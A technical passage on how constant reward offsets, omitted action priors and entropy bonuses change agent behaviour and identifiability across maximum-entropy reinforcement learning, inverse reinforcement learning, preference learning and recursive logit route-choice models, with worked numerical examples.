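Either method also satisfies the requirement of control as inference. In the route example with $\gamma=0.99$, subtracting 100 from the last step and 1 from every other step leaves no reward above zero and keeps the original 0.46 difference in return between the routes. But the amount subtracted from the last step grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches one. At $\gamma=1$ a constant potential produces no offset, so one has to choose a time limit and subtract reward for the steps the agent leaves unused.

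Leaving the shaping reward off the last step does not solve the problem. Grześ suggested this in earlier work, but explains in the 2017 paper that it fails because the potentials of the states just before the end can still differ. A constant offset left off the last step still applies to $T-1$ steps, so its total still depends on the episode's length.

The 2017 paper's counterexample has two goals one step away. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Shaping makes the first goal look better whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. A constant potential could not cause this error, because shaping would add the same amount to both goals at the same time, but it does distort comparisons between endings that happen at different times.

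*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the original 1999 guarantee as limited to endless tasks and tasks with a fixed absorbing state, and notes that the correction also works with several terminal states and varying end times. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) include the correction in their definition of potential shaping by requiring potentials to be zero at terminal states, which repeat forever with zero reward. Under that definition, a constant offset is not potential shaping in tasks with terminal states.

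### When an offset is harmless

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. An additional reward that does not come from a potential can make a wrong policy optimal, unless one assumes something more about the task. For a constant offset and an agent that maximises expected return, any of these assumptions is enough:

- From any given state, every possible trajectory has the same length. The offset then adds the same amount to all of them.
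- The task has no terminal states. With discounting, the offset adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every state.
- Episodes vary in length, but the agent cannot influence the length. The offset then adds the same expected amount to every policy.
- The same offset continues for ever after the episode ends, so that ending it changes nothing.

The third assumption does not guarantee that an offset leaves the exact posterior unchanged. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an episode lasts one step or two, and the agent chooses between two plans at the start. Plan A gives a reward of −1 at the first step and 0 at the second, if there is one. Plan B gives 0 and then −3. The expected returns are −1 for A and −1.5 for B, and an offset of −1 per step lowers both by 1.5. The variational policy therefore chooses A 62 per cent of the time with or without the offset.

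The exact posterior gives plan A a probability of 41 per cent without the offset and 33 per cent with it. Conditioning on optimality makes short episodes more likely, because they contain fewer steps that could fail to be optimal, and a negative offset strengthens this effect. Plan B looks good in short episodes, so the probability of plan A falls. This is the same optimism as in the loose plank example, applied here to the coin.

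### What demonstrations reveal about the constant

In inverse reinforcement learning, the constant $c$ is one of the unknowns. If all demonstrations and alternatives have the same length, $c$ cancels, so no amount of data can determine it.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, at a fixed horizon, the observed policy of an agent that maximises reward plus entropy leaves more than a constant offset undetermined. For any function of time and state that equals the final reward at the horizon, some reward for the earlier steps makes that policy optimal. Without discounting, adding $c$ to the function for each remaining step adds $c$ to the reward at every step before the horizon, so knowing the final reward is not enough to determine the constant offset.

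Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. Under a general test from Skalse and colleagues, data are sufficient for a purpose if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose. By this test, demonstrations of equal length are sufficient for finding the best policy in tasks of that length, but not for learning a reward that will train an agent that can end its episodes.

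With demonstrations of different lengths the constant does affect the likelihood. Take $\alpha=1$ and let $\bar T$ be the average length of the demonstrations. The log-likelihood per demonstration contains $c\bar T-\log Z_c$, and its derivative with respect to $c$ is

$$
\bar T-\mathbb{E}_c[T].
$$

The best-fitting constant therefore makes the model's expected episode length equal to the demonstrators' average length. At the fork, if we know that the rewards per step are $1+c$ and $0.5+c$, the log-odds of taking the long route are $0.5+3c$. We would then estimate $c=0$ if an expert takes the long route 62 per cent of the time, and $c=-1$ if the expert takes it 8 per cent of the time. With a hundred observed choices at the 62 per cent rate, the estimate of $c$ would have a standard error of about 0.07.

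In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) developed an exact algorithm for demonstrations of different lengths. Its partition function covers every possible trajectory up to the length of the longest demonstration. They illustrate it with a chain of four states and a single action, so trajectories differ only in whether they stop after one, two, three or four states. With zero rewards and no discounting, the four lengths are equally likely and average 2.5. A reward of −1 for every state visited gives lengths one to four probabilities of 64, 24, 9 and 3 per cent, with an average of 1.5. A reward of +1 reverses these probabilities and gives an average of 3.5.

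To make the algorithm faster, Snoswell and colleagues pad the shorter demonstrations with an auxiliary absorbing state until all have the same length. Because the auxiliary state always has a reward of zero, the probabilities of the original trajectories stay the same, including their dependence on $c$. The constant would cancel only if it also applied to the padding. Similarly, the penalty in the three-second corridor was identifiable because it stopped at the door, even though every run lasted three steps.

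The paper is less careful about this in its background section, where it cites the 1999 shaping result for the claim that positive affine transformations of the reward do not change the optimal policy. Such a transformation can include a constant offset, which can change the optimal policy when episodes vary in length, as they do in the paper's setting.

If we also require that no reward exceed zero, and keep the reward after the end at zero, continuing can never earn more than stopping. This rules out an expert whose task rewards continuing. Suppose ten demonstrations in the four-state chain have an average length of 3.5. The best-fitting constant reward within the bound is zero, which gives the model an average length of only 2.5. A reward of +1 makes the same demonstrations about 87 times as likely, but the bound excludes the right explanation before the algorithm processes any data.

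With discounting, this can be avoided if the reward function can recognise the last step. For $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 on every step gives the same preferences as a reward of 0 until the last step and −99 on that step. The second reward is never positive, but it still favours longer episodes because discounting shrinks a later penalty. This is the shaping equivalence again, and it also means that even demonstrations of different lengths cannot determine the constant if the algorithm can choose any reward for the last step. Without discounting, a fixed final penalty is equally bad whenever it comes, so it gives no reason to delay.

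In some popular test tasks, a constant reward with the right sign is enough to produce good behaviour. MountainCar ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, and CartPole ends when a pole falls over. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, an algorithm can solve both by learning only the sign of the reward, since a constant −1 gets the car up the hill and a constant +1 keeps the pole upright. A constant reward that obeys the upper bound can therefore explain expert behaviour in MountainCar but not in CartPole. The library's developers recommend evaluating such algorithms on episodes of fixed length, because the end of an episode otherwise reveals much of what the algorithm should learn from its data.

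### Preferences between clips

Many algorithms learn rewards from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person watches two short clips of behaviour, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and picks the better one. The usual *Boltzmann model* assumes that the choice depends on the total reward $R$ in each clip:

$$
P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(\sigma_2)-R(\sigma_1)\big)}.
$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that an offset of $c$ per step adds $c$ times the clip's length to each clip's total reward, which cancels when the clips are equally long. When the lengths differ, the offset changes the log-odds of preferring the first clip by $c(|\sigma_1|-|\sigma_2|)$, as it does for two trajectories at a temperature of one. If the two clips show the two routes from the fork, subtracting 1 from the reward at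 each step lowers the probability of preferring the long route from 62 per cent to 8 per cent.

Clips of unequal length therefore contain information about the constant, but an algorithm can use it only if people judge clips by their total reward. Someone might instead judge by the average reward per step, which is 1 on the short route and 0.5 on the long one. If their log-odds for the long route were −0.5, an algorithm that assumed they were judging by totals and knew the rewards up to a constant would solve $0.5+3c=-0.5$ and infer an offset of −1/3. Because this is below −1/6, the learned reward would rank the routes in the wrong order.

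Comparing clips of equal length avoids this misreading but leaves the constant undetermined. The algorithm may then learn +1 per step where the true reward is −1, and still predict the comparisons just as well. Knox and colleagues report that this problem appeared "dramatically" in their experiments, and suggest that it may partly explain why researchers so often force all episodes to the same length.

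The preferred remedy is a different model of the person's preferences, which replaces a clip's total reward with its *regret*, the amount by which the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal ends the episode. One clip shows the last two steps to the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts indifference, while the regret model predicts a preference for the first clip. If each step gave +1 instead, the regret model would predict a preference for the second, because reaching the goal would cut off all later reward. Under the regret model, preferences between equally long clips can therefore show whether ending the episode is desirable.

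The paper proves that unlimited regret-based comparisons are enough to determine a reward with the right optimal policies. The proof assumes that people follow the regret model, which requires them to recognise good behaviour. This is harder in unfamiliar tasks.

If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by total reward, the score it learns for each action is not really a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, compared two ways of using that score. Adding a constant to all the scores has no effect if the agent takes the highest-scoring action in each state, but it matters if the agent treats the scores as rewards and maximises their sum.

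The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the largest total score around any loop (a path that returns to its starting state) predicted which method did better. An agent that maximises the undiscounted sum can go round a loop with a positive total for ever and never finish the task, but it has to stop eventually if every loop has a negative total. An offset of $c$ per step adds $c$ times the number of steps to each loop's total, so even a small offset can change the sign.

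A partial remedy is to let clips run past the end of an episode, with zero reward for every step in the absorbing state. A three-step clip that finishes after two steps then contains the constant twice instead of three times, so comparing it with a clip that does not finish gives the algorithm some information about the constant. Under the regret model, the best action in every state should score zero. In 30 random grid worlds, adding such clips brought the best scores closer to zero at every training set size, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues warn that even with these clips, learning often introduces an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of the episode.

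The same paper discusses language models such as the original ChatGPT, whose developers learned a reward from people's preferences between replies. Training treated each reply as a one-step episode, even though a conversation can have many turns. Every episode therefore had the same length, so the unknown constant in the reward was harmless. If developers instead summed this reward over a whole conversation, a positive constant would reward the model for prolonging the conversation and a negative one for cutting it short.

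## When negative rewards are not negative enough: models that can be solved exactly

The corridor and the fork had only a few trajectories to add up. Many tasks set no limit on episode length, and an agent that can go round in circles then has infinitely many trajectories, however small its world. This makes the partition function an infinite sum, which can diverge even when no reward is above zero. If it diverges, dividing by it doesn't give valid probabilities.

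### A linear equation for the infinite sum

Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* describes a family of control problems that can be solved exactly. Without control, the system moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s)$. A controller can change these probabilities freely, except that it can't make an impossible move possible. The cost at each step is the sum of a cost for the current state and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. Terminal states have zero cost.

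Write the state cost as a negative reward $r(s)$, and let $V(s)$ be the best expected total of rewards minus control costs. Todorov substitutes $z(s)=\exp V(s)$, which turns the usual nonlinear equation for $V$ into a linear one:

$$
z(s)=e^{r(s)}\sum_{s'}p(s'|s)\,z(s'),\qquad z=1\text{ at terminal states}.
$$

The best controller moves to $s'$ with probability proportional to $p(s'|s)\,z(s')$. Theodorou, Dvijotham and Todorov show in *From information theoretic dualities to Path Integral and Kullback Leibler control* that $z(s)$ is also the average of the exponentiated total reward over uncontrolled trajectories from $s$. It is therefore the partition function for those trajectories, with the uncontrolled system as the prior. The exact posterior and the best controller coincide in this model because the controller can alter every transition, subject to a penalty. The robot on the loose plank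 lacked this control, so its exact posterior included changes to the transitions that it could not make.

To see when the sum is finite, collect the transitions between non-terminal states in a matrix $M$ with entries $e^{r(s)}p(s'|s)$, and let $b(s)$ be the weight of moving from $s$ straight to a terminal state. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives

$$
z=b+Mz=b+Mb+M^2b+M^3b+\dots
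$$

The power $M^n$ adds up the weights of all the ways to spend $n$ steps without finishing. In the long run, each further step multiplies this total by roughly the *spectral radius* of $M$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If the spectral radius is below one, the sum over all $n$ is finite for every starting state. If it is one or more, and every state can lead to an end, the sum is infinite for at least one starting state.

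Todorov assumes that no state cost is negative and that the uncontrolled system can reach a terminal state from anywhere. Each row of $M$ then sums to at most one, the spectral radius is below one, and a solution always exists. Control as inference leads to the same conclusion, because $z$ is the probability that every step is optimal and so cannot be infinite. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) allows any state cost function, including a negative one. This is safe at a fixed horizon, but if a task ends only when the agent reaches a goal, the spectral radius must also be below one.

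Todorov also uses the constant offset to find shortest path lengths. If every step costs $\rho$, the total cost from a state, divided by $\rho$, approaches the number of steps in the shortest path as $\rho$ grows, because a large enough offset outweighs everything else. On a small grid with $\rho=50$, rounding the results down gave exactly the right path lengths. If $\rho$ is too large, however, the weights become too small for a computer to store. A path of 15 steps at $\rho=50$ has a weight of about $e^{-750}$, which standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

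### Two loops and an exit

The guarantee for negative rewards depends on the transition probabilities adding up to one. The equation $V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$ leaves out the action prior, so it gives each action a weight of one. This makes no difference at a fixed horizon, but it can affect whether a posterior exists when the horizon is not fixed.

Suppose an agent has a single state and three actions. Two of them lead back to the same state with a reward of $r$, and the third ends the episode with a reward of 0. There are $2^n$ trajectories with $n$ loops, each with a weight of $e^{nr}$, so

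$$
Z=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}(2e^{r})^n=\frac{1}{1-2e^{r}}\quad\text{if }r<-\log 2\approx-0.693.
$$

Here $M$ is the single number $2e^r$, so its spectral radius is also $2e^r$. At $r=-0.5$ every reward is zero or less, as control as inference requires, yet the sum diverges. Each extra loop multiplies a trajectory's weight by 0.61 but doubles the number of trajectories, so their total weight grows by 21 per cent. Subtracting the maximum reward changes nothing, because the maximum is already zero.

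With a uniform prior over the three actions, each step's weight also contains a factor of one third:

$$
Z=\frac13\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\Big(\frac{2e^{r}}{3}\Big)^n,
$$

which is finite for any $r$ below $\log 1.5\approx0.405$. A reward that is never positive is therefore not enough without the prior, and not necessary with it. The average number of loops shows how behaviour changes as the reward approaches each limit:

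| Reward per loop | Average loops, no prior | Average loops, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| −0.75 | 17 | 0.5 |
| −0.7 | 145 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | diverges | 0.7 |
| 0 | diverges | 2 |
| 0.3 | diverges | 9 |
| 0.4 | diverges | 182 |
| 0.5 | diverges | diverges |

Without the prior, raising the reward from −0.75 to −0.7 makes the average episode more than eight times as long. It also slows the computation. Each round of repeated substitution multiplies the error by $2e^r$, so one more correct decimal digit takes about 8 rounds at $r=-1$ and about 336 at $r=-0.7$.

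*Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) gives a formula that explains the difference between the two columns. A model that counts every action at full weight is equivalent to one with a proper prior, proportional to $\exp(r(s,a))$, and an additional state reward of $\log\sum_a\exp(r(s,a))$. With $r=-0.5$ on the loops, this state reward is $\log 2.21\approx+0.79$. The designer's rewards are all zero or negative, but the agent behaves as if it received 0.79 for every step.

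The condition also depends on the temperature. The unweighted sum is finite when $r<-\alpha\log 2$, so a reward of −0.5 is negative enough at $\alpha=0.5$, where the agent makes 2.8 loops on average, but not at $\alpha=1$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, so does the limit on the reward. The condition for an ordinary shortest-path problem is correspondingly weaker. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, note that the problem is well defined as long as no cycle has a negative total cost. A shortest-path algorithm looks for one best path, so the number of slightly worse paths does not matter.

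In larger problems, too, the condition applies to whole cycles rather than single steps. Suppose an agent in room A can only move to room B, with a reward of 1, and from B it can either leave or return to A with a reward of −2. Each round trip multiplies the weight by $e^{-1}$, so the sum is finite even though one of the rewards is positive.

### Fitting a reward near the limit

In inverse reinforcement learning the algorithm chooses the rewards, so it may try some for which the partition function is infinite. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that with zero-reward absorbing states the partition function can fail to converge even when every other state has a negative reward. They add that if all the demonstrations finish in a finite number of steps, the partition function must converge for the best-fitting rewards.

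The loop example shows why. If the demonstrators go round $\bar n$ times on average, the log-likelihood per demonstration without the prior is

$$
\bar n\,r-\log Z=\bar n\,r+\log(1-2e^r).
$$

This falls to minus infinity as $r$ approaches $-\log 2 \approx -0.693$, so the best-fitting $r$ is below that limit. It is $-0.79$ for $\bar n=10$ and $-0.703$ even for $\bar n=100$.

A well-behaved maximum does not keep an algorithm from overshooting on the way there. The slope of the log-likelihood is again the demonstrators' average minus the model's:

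$$
\bar n-\frac{2e^r}{1-2e^r}.
$$

Suppose $\bar n=10$ and the algorithm starts at $r=-1$, where the model averages 2.8 loops. The slope is 7.2, and a step of one tenth of the slope raises $r$ to $-0.28$, where the partition function is infinite. The slope formula still gives a number there. It puts the model's average at −2.9 loops and the slope at 12.9, so the next step raises $r$ further. The slope given by the formula is positive for every $r$ above the limit, so an algorithm that follows it never brings $r$ back below the limit.

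Ziebart and colleagues also write that the partition function always converges with discounted rewards. As stated, this claim needs an action prior. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $r=-0.5$, the discounted total cannot fall below −5, so every trajectory has a weight of at least $e^{-5}$, and there are $2^n$ trajectories with $n$ loops. The plain sum of these weights therefore diverges, but their average under a uniform prior is finite.

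This could happen in their own application. They used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers to learn how drivers choose routes around Pittsburgh, on a network of over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. The destination was an absorbing state with no further cost. If each segment led to three others and all segments cost the same, that cost would have to exceed about $\log 3\approx1.10$ for the sum over all routes to converge. Their general algorithm uses a long fixed horizon instead of an infinite one, so the sum is always finite. For the taxi data, they also compared each trip only with a fixed class of reasonably good routes, which saved time and excluded most cycles.

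They also learned a constant offset that penalises each road segment by the equivalent of 1.4 seconds, in addition to the penalties for its length, type and turns.

Transport researchers reached the same equations from economics. In the *recursive logit* model, which Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, trace to a 2013 paper by Fosgerau and colleagues, a traveller chooses one road link after another. Each link has a utility, which plays the part of the reward, plus a random term that stands for whatever the researcher cannot observe. With the standard choice of distribution for that term, the expected utility of the rest of the trip is

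$$
V(s)=\mu\log\sum_{s'}\exp\Big(\frac{v(s'|s)+V(s')}{\mu}\Big),\qquad V=0\text{ at the destination}.
$$

This is the unweighted equation from control as inference with temperature $\mu$, so it may have no solution even when all utilities are negative.

Researchers usually estimate the model with a nested procedure, in which an outer routine proposes utilities, an inner one solves for $V$, and the outer routine uses the result to improve its proposal. Tran, Mai and Ha (2025), in *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models*, call this procedure computationally demanding and prone to numerical instability. When the sum diverges for the proposed utilities, the symptoms depend on the inner routine. In the loop example at $r=-0.5$, repeated substitution never converges, and $V$ eventually grows by 0.19 in every round. Solving the linear equation directly gives $z=-4.69$,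 which has no real logarithm. A program that skipped the logarithm and computed choice probabilities from $z$ would give each loop 61 per cent and the exit −21 per cent. These add up to one, so checking the total would not catch the error.

A *contraction* is a mapping that brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor, so repeated substitution converges to a single answer. According to *Undiscounted Recursive Path Choice Models* (2022), nobody had studied this convergence for recursive path choice models, despite several successful applications. The paper proves that the recursive logit equation is a contraction under certain assumptions about the parameters, but the equation for nested recursive logit, in which the temperature can vary from link to link, is not a contraction. On two real data sets, a least-squares method solved the nested equation better than two versions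 of repeated substitution did.

Another remedy is to exclude very long paths. In *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis*, Tran, Mai and Hoang (2025) give zero probability to any path whose accumulated cost exceeds a limit, such as a driver's deadline or the charge in a car's battery. To apply the limit, they include the accumulated cost in the state. If every move has a positive cost, the traveller can never return to the same place with the same accumulated cost, so the enlarged network has no cycles. The spectral radius of its matrix is therefore zero, and the equation always has exactly one solution. Tran and colleagues report stable estimates in networks with many cycles, where the standard model typically fails. They also describe earlier work by Oyama, who limited the number of moves and found that this better captured the effect of attractive road features. Such features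 raise the utility of a link, which pushes an unlimited model towards divergence.

A limit makes the sum finite, but it may then determine the predicted length. In the loop example without the prior, at $r=-0.5$, an agent that may make at most 20 loops makes 15.7 on average. Raising the limit to 100 raises the average to 95.3. This is the correct prediction for those utilities when the limit is a real deadline, but if a researcher picked the limit for convenience, the predicted length reflects that choice more than anything about the traveller.

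Excluding paths can also rule out routes that people actually take. *Cyclic flows, Markov process and stochastic traffic assignment* (1996), a forerunner of recursive logit, allowed all paths for this reason. An older algorithm by Dial considered only paths it classed as efficient, and sometimes assigned no traffic to routes that many vehicles used.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

If discounting represents a chance of stopping, a constant reward offset can change behaviour under exact inference, even in discounted tasks without terminal states, where it seemed harmless. Discounting seems to avoid the problem because it keeps the total of an endless stream of rewards finite.

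In Levine's version, where each step has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of being the last, a run lasts $T$ steps with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{T-1}$, and an offset of $c$ multiplies its weight by $e^{cT}$. At $\alpha=1$, the two factors combine into

$$
(1-\gamma)\gamma^{T-1}e^{cT}=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\big(\gamma e^{c}\big)^{T}.
$$

The fraction in front is the same for every trajectory and cancels. The posterior therefore depends on $\gamma$ and $c$ only through the product $\gamma e^c$, so adding the offset $c$ has the same effect on it as changing the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma e^c$.

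Small offsets have large effects when $\gamma$ is close to one. With $\gamma=0.99$ and no other rewards, the average run lasts 100 steps. An offset of −0.1 lowers the effective discount factor to 0.896 and the average length to 9.6 steps, while an offset of −1 lowers them to 0.364 and 1.6 steps. An offset of +0.01 raises the average length to about 20,000 steps, and above +0.01005 the sum diverges.

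This changes decisions as well as durations. Suppose a robot has a worn wheel and no way to end its task. It can repair the wheel at once for a reward of −1 and earn 0 from then on, or leave it and lose 0.05 on every step, including the first. Let $\gamma=0.99$, and suppose the robot is equally likely to do either before conditioning. The exact posterior gives the repair a probability of 69 per cent. An offset of −0.1 per step lowers this to 35 per cent, and an offset of −1 lowers it to 28 per cent. With these offsets, conditioning on optimality favours short runs, in which the repair loses more reward than it saves.

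The variational version keeps the chance of stopping at its true value. Its discounted returns are −1 for the repair and −5 for leaving the wheel alone, so the robot repairs the wheel 98 per cent of the time. An offset of −1 lowers both returns by 100, so this probability does not change.

The two versions disagree even without an offset, as their equations for $Q$ show:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{exact:}\quad & Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\big[(1-\gamma)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{V(s')}\big],\\
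\text{variational:}\quad & Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s').
\end{aligned}
$$

In the exact version, the second term cannot fall below $\log(1-\gamma)$, which is −4.6 at $\gamma=0.99$. A future with a total reward of −100 and one with −1,000 therefore have almost the same value, because the run might stop before either begins. In Todorov's terms, 4.6 is the penalty for making certain that the run stops now. Levine correctly writes that one can add a discount factor to either version by changing the dynamics in this way, but only the variational version then maximises the familiar discounted return.

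Todorov's own treatment of discounting multiplies the next state's value by $\gamma$ directly, which gives

$$
z(s)=e^{r(s)}\sum_{s'}p(s'|s)\,z(s')^{\gamma}.
$$

An offset of $c$ multiplies every $z$ by $e^{c/(1-\gamma)}$. The controller chooses $s'$ with probability proportional to $p(s'|s)\,z(s')^\gamma$, so the factor cancels and behaviour doesn't change. With discounting, however, the equation for $z$ is no longer linear, which is why Dvijotham and Todorov leave discounted problems out of their framework. Todorov found that repeated substitution still converges quickly.

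For tasks that never end, the equation stays linear if we maximise the average reward per step instead. Todorov shows that $z$ is then an eigenvector of the full matrix of weights $e^{r(s)}p(s'|s)$, and that the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue is the best average reward, net of control costs. Adding an offset $c$ to every reward multiplies the whole matrix by $e^c$, which raises the average reward by exactly $c$ but leaves the eigenvector, and therefore the controller, unchanged.

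## How the entropy bonus and the action prior act as offsets

Leaving out the action prior can make the partition function infinite. Even when it stays finite, the omission can change behaviour, because it adds the same amount to every step's reward.

Levine assumes a uniform prior, which gives each of $|\mathcal A|$ actions probability $1/|\mathcal A|$, and argues that this loses no generality because one can move any other prior into the reward. The prior then disappears from the equations. Moving a prior into the reward means adding $\alpha\log p(a|s)$ at each step, which for a uniform prior is $-\alpha\log|\mathcal A|$. This constant cancels if every episode has the same length. If the agent can end the episode, leaving the constant out has the same effect as adding $\alpha\log|\mathcal A|$ to the reward for every step before the end.

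The variational objective contains the same offset. With the prior kept in, it is the reward minus $\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the prior. For a uniform prior this equals

$$
\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))-\alpha\log|\mathcal A|\Big].
$$

The entropy $\mathcal H$ lies between zero and $\log|\mathcal A|$, so the entropy and prior terms together are never positive. Dropping the prior term leaves only the entropy bonus, which is never negative. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines the maximum entropy objective without the prior.

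### Wandering with four actions

A robot in a large hall can move in four directions, and each move has a reward of −1 until it leaves through a door. With $\alpha=1$, moving at random has an entropy bonus of $\log 4\approx1.39$, so each step contributes +0.39 in total. With $\gamma=0.99$, wandering forever is worth 38.6, while walking straight through an adjacent door is worth −1. The robot therefore does better by staying in the hall, even though the designer penalised every step.

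Restoring the prior subtracts 1.39 from every step. Wandering forever is then worth −100 and leaving at once −2.39, so the robot leaves.

Without the prior, random wandering becomes worthwhile when $\alpha\log4$ exceeds 1, which happens at a temperature of about 0.72. With 100 actions, the threshold falls to about 0.22. Listing each of the four moves twice in the software would leave the task unchanged but add $\log2\approx0.69$ to the bonus at $\alpha=1$. A uniform prior would cancel this increase.

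The entropy bonus can easily exceed the reward. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025) gives an upper limit of $(1+\alpha\log|\mathcal A|)/(1-\gamma)$ on the value of any state when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With four actions, $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the reward contributes 100 to this limit and the entropy bonus contributes about 139.

However, the prior does not make the objective neutral about episode length. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step for balancing a pole, and only one of its four actions keeps the pole up at any moment. Choosing that action with certainty incurs a penalty of 1.39 per step at $\alpha=1$, for a net reward of −0.39. The robot does better to act at random and let the pole fall. Without the prior, the same policy would have a net reward of +1 per step.

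### Continuous actions and units

When actions are continuous, the entropy depends on the units used to measure them. A uniform distribution over a range of width $w$ has an entropy of $\log w$, which is negative if $w$ is below one. Multiplying every action by $k$ adds $\log k$ to the entropy for each action dimension, so the bonus rises by $\alpha\log k$ per dimension at every step.

For example, expressing the target angles of a robot arm's six joints in degrees instead of radians multiplies the actions by 57.3 and adds about 24 to the entropy bonus per step at $\alpha=1$, although the arm moves in the same way. Rescaling can also change the sign of the bonus. A one-dimensional action chosen uniformly at random between −1 and 1 has an entropy of +0.69, so the bonus favours long episodes. If the software represents the same movements by numbers between −0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is −1.61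 and the bonus favours short ones. The divergence from a uniform prior over the range stays the same, because rescaling changes both densities by the same factor.

The sign of the entropy bonus can also change during training, even if the action's units stay fixed. A normal distribution has zero entropy at a standard deviation of about 0.24. A policy that starts out wider than this and narrows below it receives a bonus at each step early in training and a penalty later.

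### Entropy bonuses in episodic tasks

Soft actor-critic trains two neural networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates future return. The actor's training uses entropy to keep the current choice random, while the critic's estimate counts entropy at later steps as reward. Only the critic's use of entropy can make a longer episode look better. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call this distortion *reward inflation*, because the bonus raises rewards before the end of an episode but not after it.

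The test used a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and receives a reward of −0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode ends. Actions are numbers from −1 to 1, and only those of 0.8 or more move the agent right. With $\alpha=0.2$, uniformly random actions earn an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, so the net reward per step is about +0.09.

Yu and colleagues compared ordinary soft actor-critic with a version that removes entropy from the critic and a version that subtracts the running average of the bonus, training each nine times. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.2, the ordinary version made hardly any progress, while the other two learned the task. When the algorithm could adjust $\alpha$, the ordinary version eventually succeeded every time, but took longer. In a further test, reaching the right end no longer ended the episode, and all three versions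 did equally well. This is good evidence that the offset caused the original failure, since the agent still received the bonus, but it no longer depended on when the agent finished.

A simulated two-legged robot behaved similarly. It could earn a total of 300 by walking to a distant point, and falling ended the episode with a reward of −100. After about a million training steps with the ordinary algorithm, the robot learned to do the splits and stay there until the 1,600-step time limit, collecting the entropy bonus. The bonus had largely decayed by 1.2 million steps, but the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million. Staying put also avoids the penalty for falling, so the bonus was not the only incentive. With the two modified versions of the algorithm, the robot nevertheless abandoned the splits quickly.

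The offset does not explain all the differences that Yu and colleagues found. Removing entropy from the critic also helped on two robot-arm tasks without terminal states, where a constant bonus should be harmless. They suggest that the bonus keeps changing as $\alpha$ falls, so the critic has to fit a changing target, and that the bonus can also distract from the task. On three standard locomotion tasks that end when the robot becomes unstable, the versions performed almost the same.

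*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which the entropy bonus makes a bad state more attractive than a good one. The first action leads to one of the two states, each reached by half of the action range. In the good state, a tenth of the range gives a reward of 1 and the rest gives −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. At $\alpha=1$, the bad state is worth more because the agent can act at random there without lowering its reward, whereas in the good state it must act precisely to avoid the −20. The best policy under the entropy objective therefore enters the good state only about 42 per cent of the time. The offset cannot be responsible, and subtracting a constant from each step's reward would not help, because every episode has two steps.

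In tests on 20 Atari games with five training runs each, Asad and colleagues found that removing entropy only from the critic substantially improved a version of soft actor-critic for discrete actions. Their comparison removes both the constant part of the bonus and its differences between states, so it does not show how much each contributed. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) keeps the entropy estimate but gives it a separate critic, so that it cannot inflate the reward estimate. The method then sets a target for the discounted entropy of the whole trajectory instead of one for each step.

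### Using the offset as a reward for survival

An offset that favours long episodes is useful if the designer wants the agent to keep going. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) build a method on this for tasks with limits the agent should respect at every step, such as a cap on the torque at a robot's knee.

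A *continuation probability* $\beta(s,a)$ is one when the agent respects every limit and falls as violations grow. In the experiments it is $\exp(-\lambda v)$, where $v$ is the total violation at that step and $\lambda$ sets the severity. It multiplies both the reward and the discount factor:

$$
\tilde r(s,a)=\beta(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad \tilde\gamma(s,a)=\gamma\,\beta(s,a).
$$

A violation reduces the agent's present reward and all its later rewards. With $\lambda=0.2$, a violation of 1 multiplies both by 0.82, and ten such steps in a row reduce the later rewards to 14 per cent of their full value.

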